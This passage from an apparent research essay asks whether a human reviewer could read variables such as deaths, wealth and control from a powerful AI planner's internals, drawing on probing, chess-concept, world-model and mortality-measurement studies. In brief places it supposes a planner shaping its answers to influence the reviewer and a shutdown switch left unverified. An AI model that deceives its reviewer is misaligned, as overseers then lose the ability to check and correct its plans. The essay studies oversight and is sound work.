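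Most of the similarity was in the earlier layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, which suggests that the models encoded the problems similarly but differed much more in later processing. A planner's forecasts are more likely to emerge late in the computation than early, so a reviewer may not find them in a familiar form.

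The natural abstraction hypothesis also requires networks to resemble people. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans of people who read, heard or watched the same material. Most fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from a model's representations. Several found that larger models gave better predictions. But when one study compared each model with an untrained model of the same design and width, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, an amount comparable to a child's experience, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Beyond that amount, learning more about language seems to do little to make a model more like a brain.

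### Models that predict the effects of actions

Unlike classifying photographs, planning requires a model of what actions will do. The experiment closest to planning is in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), where Li, Ma and colleagues trained world models for five simulated tasks: finding a way through a maze, getting past a wall, pushing a T-shaped block, moving a rope, and moving a pile of grains. Each model had a fixed vision network, which turned camera images into numbers, and a predictor, which learned to forecast the next image's numbers from recent images and actions. The predictors all had the same six-layer design, but the vision networks differed.

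Li and colleagues compared the predictors with a reference model that used a small version of DINOv2 and planned well. Over ten passes through the training data, predictors built on two other vision networks, SigLIP and MAE, increased their neighbour overlap with the reference model in most tasks. The predictors did not simply inherit this similarity from the vision networks, because after one pass the overlap was usually lower inside the predictors than between the vision networks, and it then often recovered as the predictors learned. Further training, up to 50 passes, sometimes raised the overlap and sometimes lowered it.

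A predictor built on ResNet, an older kind of vision network, stayed far from the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to its different architecture. But the ResNet predictor was also much worse at planning, succeeding in 26 per cent of block-pushing trials against 90 per cent for the reference model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of competence.

The more informative test was to join the first three layers of one predictor to the last three layers of another. Li and colleagues froze both halves and trained only small adapters to translate between them. They then measured how often the combined model planned successfully:

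| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

In the maze, every combination worked fairly well. On the wall task, the MAE model was the weakest of the three on its own, and combinations that began with its layers almost always failed. An adapter can't add information that is missing from the first half's output. Combinations that ended with MAE layers did much better, and SigLIP followed by MAE did nearly as well as the MAE model alone.

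Translation worked better from a stronger model to a weaker one, which is the direction the reviewer needs. The result suggests that two models can contain much of the same information about the effects of actions, in forms that a small adapter can convert. But the predictors shared a design and learned the same task, and none of the tasks involved people. A reviewer of a real plan might have no model similar enough to the planner's to translate into.

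### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models allow a test that involves less human language. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take atoms' three-dimensional positions as input, while others take a line of text listing the atoms and their bonds. The more accurately a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model. Representations in text-based models also resembled those in position-based models. For the small, stable molecules in that comparison, the list of bonds largely determines the shape, so the two inputs contain nearly the same information.

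The representations were also simpler than their length suggests. Edamadaka and colleagues estimated how many independent numbers are needed to describe how a model's representations vary across a dataset. For most models, the estimate was about five for small molecules and about ten for a more varied set of materials. This is encouraging for the idea that a few variables can summarise a complicated system. But the number depends on the variety of the examples, and nobody has made the same estimate for models of a society.

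For a reviewer, the most important result from Edamadaka and colleagues is that nearly all the models, good and bad, produced similar representations of unfamiliar inputs, and these contained little information. Most of the models that take atomic positions were trained on a large collection of materials. On similar materials, the accurate models had very similar representations, while the inaccurate ones differed both from them and from one another. On molecules very unlike those materials, the models' representations matched less closely in near neighbours but more closely in overall arrangement, and errors in predicted energy were larger.

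A planner's model and a reviewer's model may represent an unprecedented plan in similar ways because neither can distinguish the outcomes that matter. The reviewer would have to check accuracy separately, and a new plan has no past results to check against.

### Why a similarity score cannot identify a variable

None of these experiments tested whether networks represent deaths, wealth or control, and an overall similarity score could not have shown this. Suppose two networks each record 20 unrelated facts about every input, with equal strength. Nineteen of the facts are the same, but the first network's twentieth is the number of deaths and the second's is the amount of rainfall. With many inputs, their CKA is 19/20, or 0.95, although only one of them records deaths. If deaths were instead the only fact they shared, their CKA would be about 0.05, although both would record deaths.

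Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base a more general objection on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose something in a person's brain becomes active whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. The correlation alone does not determine whether this activity represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Similarity between two networks does not help, because both may respond to the horse. Two networks could likewise represent exactly the same variable, one that tracks only the deaths hospitals report. The matching step would then fail even though the networks had converged. Landau and Keren recommend studying what a representation does inside the system, including which later computations use it and how it contributes to success or failure.

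The networks' training data also limits what their agreement can show. The vision and language models learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write. They may share categories because those categories reflect real structure in the world or because people selected the data for both. The scientific models avoid much of this problem, but they model atoms rather than the everyday things that people photograph and write about.

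The networks were also far from superhuman. The largest had 72 billion parameters, and those of Bangachev and colleagues had at most 4 billion. Bangachev and colleagues put the largest current language models at over a trillion. Extending the trend to models that large would be risky even if the trend were steady, and it may not be. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the original Wikipedia test with newer language models, agreement with vision models stopped rising as the language models improved. The scores would be the same whether the models already share most of what images and captions have in common or stronger models are beginning to organise the world in their own ways, and either could be the reason.

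## Searches for specific variables inside strong predictors and planners

Researchers can check whether a network records a specific variable, such as deaths, which an overall similarity score cannot show. According to the tracking step, a planner that predicts the world well enough must determine the reviewer's variables. Theorists have tested this idea by working out what an agent must know to succeed, and experimenters have searched trained networks for variables that people use.

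### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve enough multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always observes the current one, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, or a choice among several such sequences. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable.

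Someone who observes only the agent's choices can then work out what its actions do. Suppose an agent runs a small power network in which restarting a tripped line works with probability *p*. An experimenter gives it the goal of trying the restart 10 times and getting the result it committed to with its first action, either "at most *r*" successes or "more than *r*". If *p* is 0.3, a perfect agent chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 2 or less and "at most *r*" when *r* is 3 or more. From the switch at 3, the experimenter can tell that *p* is between about 0.26 and 0.35, and more tries narrow the range.

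In general, the experimenter's estimate *q* of the probability satisfies

|*q* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If δ is 0.1 and *n* is 1,001, the estimate is within 0.024 of the truth for an event with a 50% chance, and within 0.0015 for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance. But an estimate of zero would also be within 0.0015, so the agent could meet the bound without having learned that the rare event can happen. The guarantee about natural latents had the same weakness with rare disasters.

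The agent also has to pursue goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can recover even part of a model from the choices of agents that are good only at achieving immediate results. Other requirements seem less strict in practice. In a simulated environment with 20 states, they recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

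*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that observe only part of their environment. The second extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the experimenter still states the goals in terms of the true states. The agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, so it only needs to know which option was more likely at the start. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know anything about the underlying states.

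Neither theorem identifies the abstractions an agent uses, because the experimenter supplies the list of states. A planner that reliably achieved goals stated in terms of deaths would have to encode how its actions affect deaths, but a planner whose goals all concerned meter readings might not. The experimenter also could not list only deaths, wealth and control as the states. Next year's deaths depend on people's ages and health as well as this year's total, so those three variables would break the rule that the present state is enough to predict the next.

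Richens and colleagues add that their method recovers how the environment actually behaves, which may differ from what the agent believes, and that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. But if the agent acts consistently with its beliefs, the same either-or goals reveal those beliefs, even if they are wrong. A reviewer could in principle use these goals to find out how many deaths a planner expects, provided the planner pursued each one in earnest and did not choose its answers to influence the reviewer.

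### Reading economic statistics from language models

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. Researchers therefore have to examine real networks to find out which variables they contain. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to estimate a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. The simplest probes compute this estimate as a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer. Researchers choose the weights using cases where they know the right answer, then test the probe on other cases.

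Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, applied this method to statistics about regions and companies. They gave the language model Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". A probe then estimated the figure from the 4,096 numbers in the 25th of the model's 32 layers. For US counties, they tested each probe only on states it had not been trained on. They compared the probes' estimates with the model's own written answers.

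The scores in the table are rank correlations, where 1 means the estimates put all the regions or companies in the right order and 0 means their order is unrelated to the true one.

| Statistic | Places or companies | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Income per person | US counties | 0.73 | 0.61 |
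| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Disposable household income | EU regions | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Life expectancy | EU regions | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people | EU regions | 0.62 | −0.43 |
| Total assets | US companies | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The written answers roughly matched or beat the probes for familiar statistics such as population, but were much worse for obscure ones. Probes trained on only 50 known cases beat the written answers on nearly every statistic. A reasoning model's answers were not consistently better than those of the ordinary model it was based on, even though it typically wrote about 1,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, compared with 8 for the ordinary model. A probe on the ordinary model beat both models' written answers on most statistics.

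These results are encouraging for wealth, since income and company assets are among the easiest statistics to read. None of the statistics measured control, and the closest to deaths was life expectancy, which statisticians calculate from death rates. For life expectancy, the written answer did better in EU regions, but the probe did better for women in UK districts, by 0.80 to 0.70. Buckmann and colleagues also cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used a probe on Llama 2 to read when historical figures had died.

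However, the reviewer needs forecasts, and these were published figures for past years, some of which were probably in the model's training data. Rank correlation also measures only the order of the estimates, so estimates that were half of every county's true population would still score 1.

A reviewer would also need cases with known values for each variable. When Buckmann and colleagues trained a probe on some statistics and applied it to a different one, it usually did worse than the model's written answers. When they added those answers to the training data as rough labels for the new statistic, the probe beat them by 7.2 percentage points on average. A reviewer could try this with a planner's statements about deaths, but if the planner consistently understated deaths, the probe would learn to understate them too.

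A probe can also fail on cases unlike those it was trained on, and a plan that nobody has tried is such a case. Buckmann and colleagues trained probes on whole US states, German administrative districts and large EU regions, then applied them to smaller areas. The probes still beat the written answers on most statistics, but for population, the probes on Llama models did worse than random guessing.

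### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

Language models learn from text in which people discuss income and unemployment, so we would expect them to contain these concepts. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero (2017) is a better test of whether a system would arrive at human concepts on its own, because it learned only by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The network plays far better than any person when combined with a search through possible continuations.

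In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for well over a hundred human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, excluding its search. The concepts ranged from whether a player still has both bishops to the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives a position. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts with a numerical value, they measured *r*², the share of the variation that the probe explained, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a probe that always gives the average.

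Early in training, the probes could hardly read Stockfish's score. After 64,000 of the million training steps, they explained over 75 per cent of its variation from the tenth layer onwards. Many other concepts started to become readable after about 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar results. The probes could read many concepts more accurately from inside the network than from the board position it received as input, which suggests the network computed these concepts rather than just copying them from the input.

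McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore an imminent capture because its search will find it, whereas AlphaZero's network has to do some of the looking ahead itself. The probe had therefore found a quantity that was close to Stockfish's score but differed in a few important positions. The matching step could fail in the same way for deaths, and an average accuracy score might not show it.

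The probes couldn't read some concepts, especially ones about pawns. The network may still have represented them, since the probes could use only a small fraction of the numbers in each layer and might miss information spread over many of them.

### Concepts that fade in the later layers

In the fully trained AlphaZero network, probes read some concepts, such as threats and imbalances between the two sides' pieces, most accurately in an early layer and much less accurately in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either used and then discarded the information or converted it into a form that cannot be recovered with a weighted sum. Other concepts, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate, became steadily easier to read in deeper layers.

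In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a more general decline in a different network, which has 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes were typically 70 to 85 per cent accurate in layers 2 to 5 but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate by layer 15. They conclude that networks' thinking becomes less like ours as they get better at chess.

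This conclusion does not follow from a comparison of layers, because a later layer is not a stronger player than an earlier one, and the last few layers only have to produce a move. It is better to compare weaker and stronger versions of the same network. McGrath and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and found that many human concepts became easier to read from the network as it improved. One exception was the imbalance between the two sides' pieces, which became harder to read in the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. Overall, AlphaZero's progress fits Harwood's view less well than it fits Wentworth's view that more capable systems converge on shared concepts.

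Where a variable is in a network still matters to a reviewer. A reviewer who probed only the last layer of a planner might conclude that the planner did not track deaths, even if an earlier layer had computed the number and later layers had used it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles each player's back-row pieces at the start. The same strategic principles apply, but memorised openings are useless, and the network plays much worse. Probes trained on ordinary chess lost 1 to 12 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the concept and the type of probe. For example, the best probe for recognising a well-placed knight fell from 84 to 72 per cent. The drop could mean either that the network had stopped computing the concept or that it had started to record it differently. A reviewer who tests a probe on familiar plans and then applies it to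 an unfamiliar one would face the same uncertainty.

### Whether a network uses what a probe finds

A probe can do well by reading something correlated with its target variable, then fail when a plan changes that correlation. Suppose most deaths linked to the electricity supply happen in cold weather. A probe trained to read deaths from a planner could do well by reading the temperature. If the planner then proposed insulating every home, cold weather would kill far fewer people, but the probe would still report deaths whenever the temperature fell.

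McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot distinguish a concept from something correlated with it. Even when a probe does detect the concept, the network might not use that information. Researchers usually address these problems by intervening on the network's internal activity and checking whether its output changes as expected. Interventions can mislead too, because they may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

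Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether AlphaZero uses human strategic concepts to choose its moves. For each of several concepts, they found a direction in the network's activity that distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it. They then pushed the activity slightly in that direction while the network attempted puzzles that require the concept. The network then solved more puzzles, and the improvement was greatest for the directions that had best distinguished new positions. This is good evidence that the network uses at least some of these concepts.

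Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) later studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in finer detail. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they replaced parts of its network with simpler components and traced the pathways that led to a move. In a case study, the pathways corresponded to tactical considerations that people can understand and check. But according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), habits that Leela's network has learned can override its own calculation of what will happen a few moves later. A planner might likewise contain an accurate forecast of deaths that has no effect on the plan it proposes. The reviewer could still use the forecast, but could not assume that the planner had taken it into account.

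### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They compared lines of play that its search preferred with inferior alternatives from the same position. For each comparison, they looked for a direction in the network's activity that scored the preferred line higher at every step. They wanted the direction to depend on as few activation values as possible, so that it would capture a single idea.

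They then discarded most of the candidate concepts. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved at choosing the right moves after studying examples of it. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The concept also had to be novel, meaning that patterns in AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns in human games did. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest.

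Four leading grandmasters attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. From the percentages and the number of puzzles per stage, their scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
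| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group that practised on other puzzles, and the second set may have been easier than the first, so some of the improvement may not have come from learning the concepts. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space at the cost of a pawn, but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept.

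The new concepts were partly familiar. One combined placing one's own pieces better with restricting the opponent's, and was closely related to the well-known concept of space. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness in Black's pawns. In one continuation, this made it worthwhile to give up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster who had missed the bishop move called it "clever" after seeing the analysis. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. For example, it gives less priority than people do to getting the king to safety early.

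The results suggest that a superhuman planner can have useful concepts that people lack while sharing many of theirs. But they are weak evidence of how many of its concepts people could never learn, because the researchers had already removed the candidates that were hard to teach to another network. Chess players also have an advantage over the reviewer of the grid plan, because the rules define checkmate even if the players and AlphaZero assess king safety differently.

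### Accurate predictions without a coherent model

The strongest evidence against the tracking step comes from networks that predict well but seem not to have learned the variables that explain their data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions in new systems with an *R*² above 0.9999.

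Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. In Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. When they searched for a formula that matched the network's answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities as inputs, the search found the correct law every time.

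The test was harder for the network than for the comparison model. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions contained little information about that mass, which is one of the three quantities in Newton's law. But this cannot explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

The result does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The theorem requires an agent to encode accurate predictions of what will happen next, which the orbit network does, but the predictions need not come from a single compact law. A reviewer may still be able to get an answer from an incoherent network. As long as the predictions remain accurate, an astronomer could fit an orbit to the predicted positions and calculate the planet's acceleration from it, without looking inside the network.

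Experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move from the moves so far, and about 90 per cent or more of their top predictions were legal. To test whether the networks organised games by board position, the researchers labelled each position 0 or 1 at random and gave the networks a few labelled examples. A network that organises games this way should give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position.

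On this test, where 1 is perfect, a trained transformer (the design behind most language models) scored 0.703, and one that had never learned Othello scored 0.708. Training also lowered its score for telling different positions apart, from 0.843 to 0.624. The networks tended to group positions that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it sometimes put pieces in the wrong places, but these incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

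Such a network has learned a summary that reflects its training task and not the board. A planner trained mainly to forecast electricity demand might similarly treat two situations as the same if they lead to the same demand but different numbers of deaths. Training on many kinds of records would make this less likely, because sooner or later deaths would affect something the planner had to predict. The planner is more likely to miss differences in human control, because those records may never show whether an unused shutdown switch works.

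Vafa and colleagues also trained the Othello networks to report coarse facts about the board, such as which player had more pieces. Networks that had organised games more closely by board position learned these facts better. So a planner without a coherent model of society might be harder to teach about deaths, even if it forecast its usual records well.

An earlier study by Keyon Vafa and others found a similar problem in a network trained on taxi routes in New York. On ordinary journeys, the network nearly always gave legal directions, but its routes implied a street map with streets that do not exist, and it did badly when it had to take detours. A reviewer who checks a planner's forecasts only under normal conditions might likewise miss a fault that matters once the plan changes how the grid works.

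These networks were small, and each had learned one narrow task, so a general planner may do better. The orbit network had 109 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as a medium-sized language model. Researchers can also build in some of the structure they want. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pablo Lemos and others built Newton's laws of motion into a network and used it to recover his law of gravitation from orbital data. The reviewer of the grid plan has no comparable laws to build in for how a society responds to hourly electricity prices.

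## How redundantly the world records deaths, wealth and control

Like the Othello networks, a planner may fail to learn a variable that makes no difference to the records it has to predict. Relatedly, the theorem about shared variables covers only quantities that one can work out from each of two separate sources. Demographers, economists and political scientists have compared such sources for deaths, wealth and political control, though usually for other reasons.

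Agreement between sources is good evidence of redundancy only if the sources are independent. Two newspapers that copy the same press release will agree, but they count as one record.

### The death toll of the pandemic

Governments reported 5.94 million deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Many people died of the disease without taking a test, and others died because they could not get medical care. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the total number of deaths minus the number they would have expected without the pandemic.

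*Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), estimated 18.2 million excess deaths. A World Health Organization team led by William Msemburi estimated 14.83 million, Gizmodo reported. A news report on the site Desdemona Despair puts *The Economist*'s estimate at about 16 million. The highest figure is 23 per cent above the lowest. IHME's 95 per cent uncertainty interval, 17.1 to 19.6 million, excludes both other estimates, so at least one team probably underestimated its uncertainty.

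The main reason for the spread is missing data. Only 52 per cent of countries had national figures for all deaths. For the others, the WHO team pieced together local figures or used data from other countries. Breakdowns in HealthDay's *Pandemic's Two-Year Global Death Toll May Be Close to 15 Million* (2022) and SHEA's *Updated COVID-19 Global Death Toll Estimate Is Three Times What Records Indicate* show where the two teams disagree (in millions of excess deaths):

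| | IHME | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1.07 | 1.1 |
| India | 4.07 | 4.7 |
| Everywhere else | 13.1 | 9.0 |

Russia registers nearly all deaths, and the WHO and IHME estimates for it differ by about 3 per cent. For India, where the data were incomplete, the WHO figure is 15 per cent higher than IHME's. For the rest of the world, IHME's figure is 45 per cent higher than the WHO's.

The world records deaths from a particular cause much less redundantly than total deaths. According to the Oman Observer's *Covid death toll far exceeds reported by countries*, the WHO's estimate of excess deaths was about 12 times the official COVID-19 toll in Egypt and 8 times in Pakistan. A reviewer should therefore ask about deaths from all causes, because that count doesn't depend on which cause a doctor writes on the certificate. But excess deaths also reflect the pandemic's indirect effects. Gizmodo notes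 that fatal car crashes increased in the United States during the pandemic, while many other causes of death seem to have become less common.

### Deaths that are on no list

Statisticians can use the overlap between incomplete lists of deaths to estimate how many deaths are on none of them. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

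Suppose that after a disaster, a town's register lists 400 deaths and a household survey lists 300, with 240 names on both. The register includes 240 of the survey's 300 deaths, or 80 per cent. If it includes the same share of all deaths, the total is 400/0.8, or 500. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of names on both. The two lists together name 460 people, so about 40 are on neither.

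This assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. Suppose another 100 people died in a district that neither the registrar nor the interviewers could reach. The lists and the estimate of 500 would stay the same, although 600 people had died. With a third list, statisticians can allow for some kinds of dependence between the first two, but several models may then fit the data about equally well.

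*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the first nine months of the Gaza war. Its three lists came from hospital records, an online survey and social media obituaries. It estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The Gaza Ministry of Health's count was about 40 per cent lower. However, the ministry produced two of the three lists, and other plausible models gave intervals ranging from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths.

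Those criticisms come from *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), which also estimates deaths without using the ministry's lists. Interviewers visited 2,000 households and asked what had happened to each of the 9,729 people who had lived in them before the war. From the 393 violent deaths reported, the paper estimates that 75,200 people had died violently by 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure of 49,090 was 35 per cent lower. UN Women's *The cost of war in Gaza on women and girls* (2026) adds a third method, demographic reconstruction, and concludes that all three point to an undercount of about 35 to 42 per cent.

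This is close agreement for a war zone, but the sources could still share errors. If everyone in a household died, nobody was left to interview. The interviewers also could not enter Gaza City, Rafah or the north, so they relied on people who had fled those areas and assumed that those who stayed had died at similar rates.

Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, recommend treating the officially recorded share of deaths as uncertain. If that share is *p*, the true toll is the reported toll divided by *p*. The ministry reported 49,090 deaths, so a *p* of 0.65 gives a true toll of about 75,500, and 0.58 gives about 84,600. A reviewer could use the whole range instead of a single count.

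### Who counts as dead, and by when

Some deaths are hard to classify as violent or non-violent. Middle East Online's *Gaza death toll 50% higher than reported, says Lancet study* describes "grey zone" deaths, such as sepsis from an untreated injury, which officials often do not classify as violent. Spagat and colleagues estimated 8,540 more non-violent deaths than expected without the war. An earlier projection had put non-violent deaths at up to four times the violent toll, which would be about 300,000, though indirect deaths can continue for years after a war. Another 12,200 people were missing, and nobody knew how many were dead.

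Disputes over brain death are usually about when someone died. In 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead because her brain had permanently stopped working. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to that criterion, and a ventilator supported her until 2018. Each state issued a death certificate, with dates more than four years apart. Whether she belongs in the count of deaths for 2013 depends on the definition of death, but she belongs in the count for the whole decade under either definition.

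The choice of period matters more for deaths that a plan merely brings forward. Suppose a blackout in January kills 15 frail people, 6 of whom would otherwise have died between February and December. It adds 15 deaths to January's total but only 9 to the year's. Over a century or so it adds none, because all 15 would have died by then anyway. A reviewer who asks how many deaths a plan will cause therefore has to specify a period, or ask instead how many years of life people will lose.

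Even a perfect register would not reveal those 9 extra deaths, because the annual count in a town with 500 deaths varies by about 22 through chance alone. If the same thing happened in 1,000 such towns, the 9,000 extra deaths would far exceed the chance variation of about 700. National figures could show the increase, unless something else, such as a bad influenza season, changed the total by a similar amount.

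### Wealth from satellite images

Household surveys of wealth are expensive and infrequent, so economists also estimate wealth from other data. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, explain that night-time lights are a useful guide to the economic activity of whole countries. But the images are too coarse to distinguish neighbourhoods, and the poorest regions are nearly all dark. Other researchers have used mobile-phone records. A newer option is a general-purpose geographic embedding, a list of numbers that summarises many kinds of data about a small area. *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026) describes one called AlphaEarth, which produces 64 numbers for each 10-metre square.

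Zheng and colleagues trained a model called Tempov on three million pairs of satellite images. Each pair showed the same place in different seasons, so that the model would learn to ignore seasonal changes. They then trained it further to predict an index of household wealth, which combined items such as radios, bicycles and flooring materials. For places outside its training data, the model explained these shares of the variation in the index:

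| | Malawi | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the first census | 87% | 74% |
| Wealth at the second census, ten years later | 85% | 73% |
| Change between the two | 69% | 46% |

The typical error in predicting wealth at Malawi's first census was about 36 per cent of the error from guessing the average everywhere. For the change in wealth in Mozambique, it was about 73 per cent. Rival models, including general-purpose ones for satellite images, often predicted the changes hardly better than chance. A single Tempov model for all of Africa explained 63 per cent of the variation in wealth levels.

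Houses, roads and fields therefore contain much of the same information about wealth as a household survey. But the reviewer of the grid plan needs to know how wealth will change, and changes are harder to see than levels.

The index also leaves out bank deposits, shares and debts. Zheng and colleagues note that a lack of suitable data makes it hard to test whether the method works for income or consumption. Their maps divide Africa into squares 6 kilometres wide and do not show how wealth is distributed within each square. If hourly electricity prices saved half the households in a square £300 a year and cost the other half £300, even a perfect map of averages would show no change, so it could not answer the reviewer's question about who would gain and who would lose.

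### Owners who do not want to be found

Some people conceal what they own, which hides both wealth and control. The beneficial owner of a company is the person who ultimately profits from it or controls it, regardless of whose name is on the documents.

Suppose company A owns 60 per cent of the business that will run the new power lines, company B owns 60 per cent of A, and one woman owns 60 per cent of B. She is entitled to only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, of the business's profits. But she can outvote the other shareholders at every level, so she decides what the business does. A rule requiring disclosure only from people entitled to more than 25 per cent of the profits would miss her. If someone else held her shares in B under a private agreement, her name might appear only in that agreement.

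In 2016, journalists began publishing stories from the Panama Papers, 11.5 million documents leaked from one law firm. The documents named the owners of many offshore companies, whom the public could not otherwise have identified. If only one firm's files record who owns a company, that fact is not recorded redundantly. A planner with enough data might still infer the owner from payments and decisions, but the reviewer would have no second record to check the answer against.

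### The dispute over democratic decline

Political scientists face a similar problem when they measure how much control citizens have over their governments. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project combines factual data with expert judgements. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts take part. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* reports that the project found nearly a quarter of countries were becoming less democratic in 2025.

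Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for democratic decline in indicators that require little judgement. They reasoned that if leaders were escaping democratic control, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. But their rate of losses had hardly changed since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote had, if anything, fallen in recent years. Leaders were not evading term limits more often. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were being killed for their work.

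Little and Meng consider two explanations for the discrepancy. Experts may have become more pessimistic, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that factual indicators miss. They argue that expert bias probably explains at least some of it but do not rule out the second explanation. They also point out that V-Dem's experts often disagree. On a typical question, the standard deviation of their answers is 20 to 25 per cent of the scale.

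Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who produce V-Dem, reply in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that growing pessimism would have led many experts to lower their earlier ratings. But fewer than 1.4 per cent changed any rating in 2019 or later, and those who did showed no consistent bias towards pessimism. General pessimism should also have lowered scores almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 scores fell significantly in 32 countries, rose in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100.

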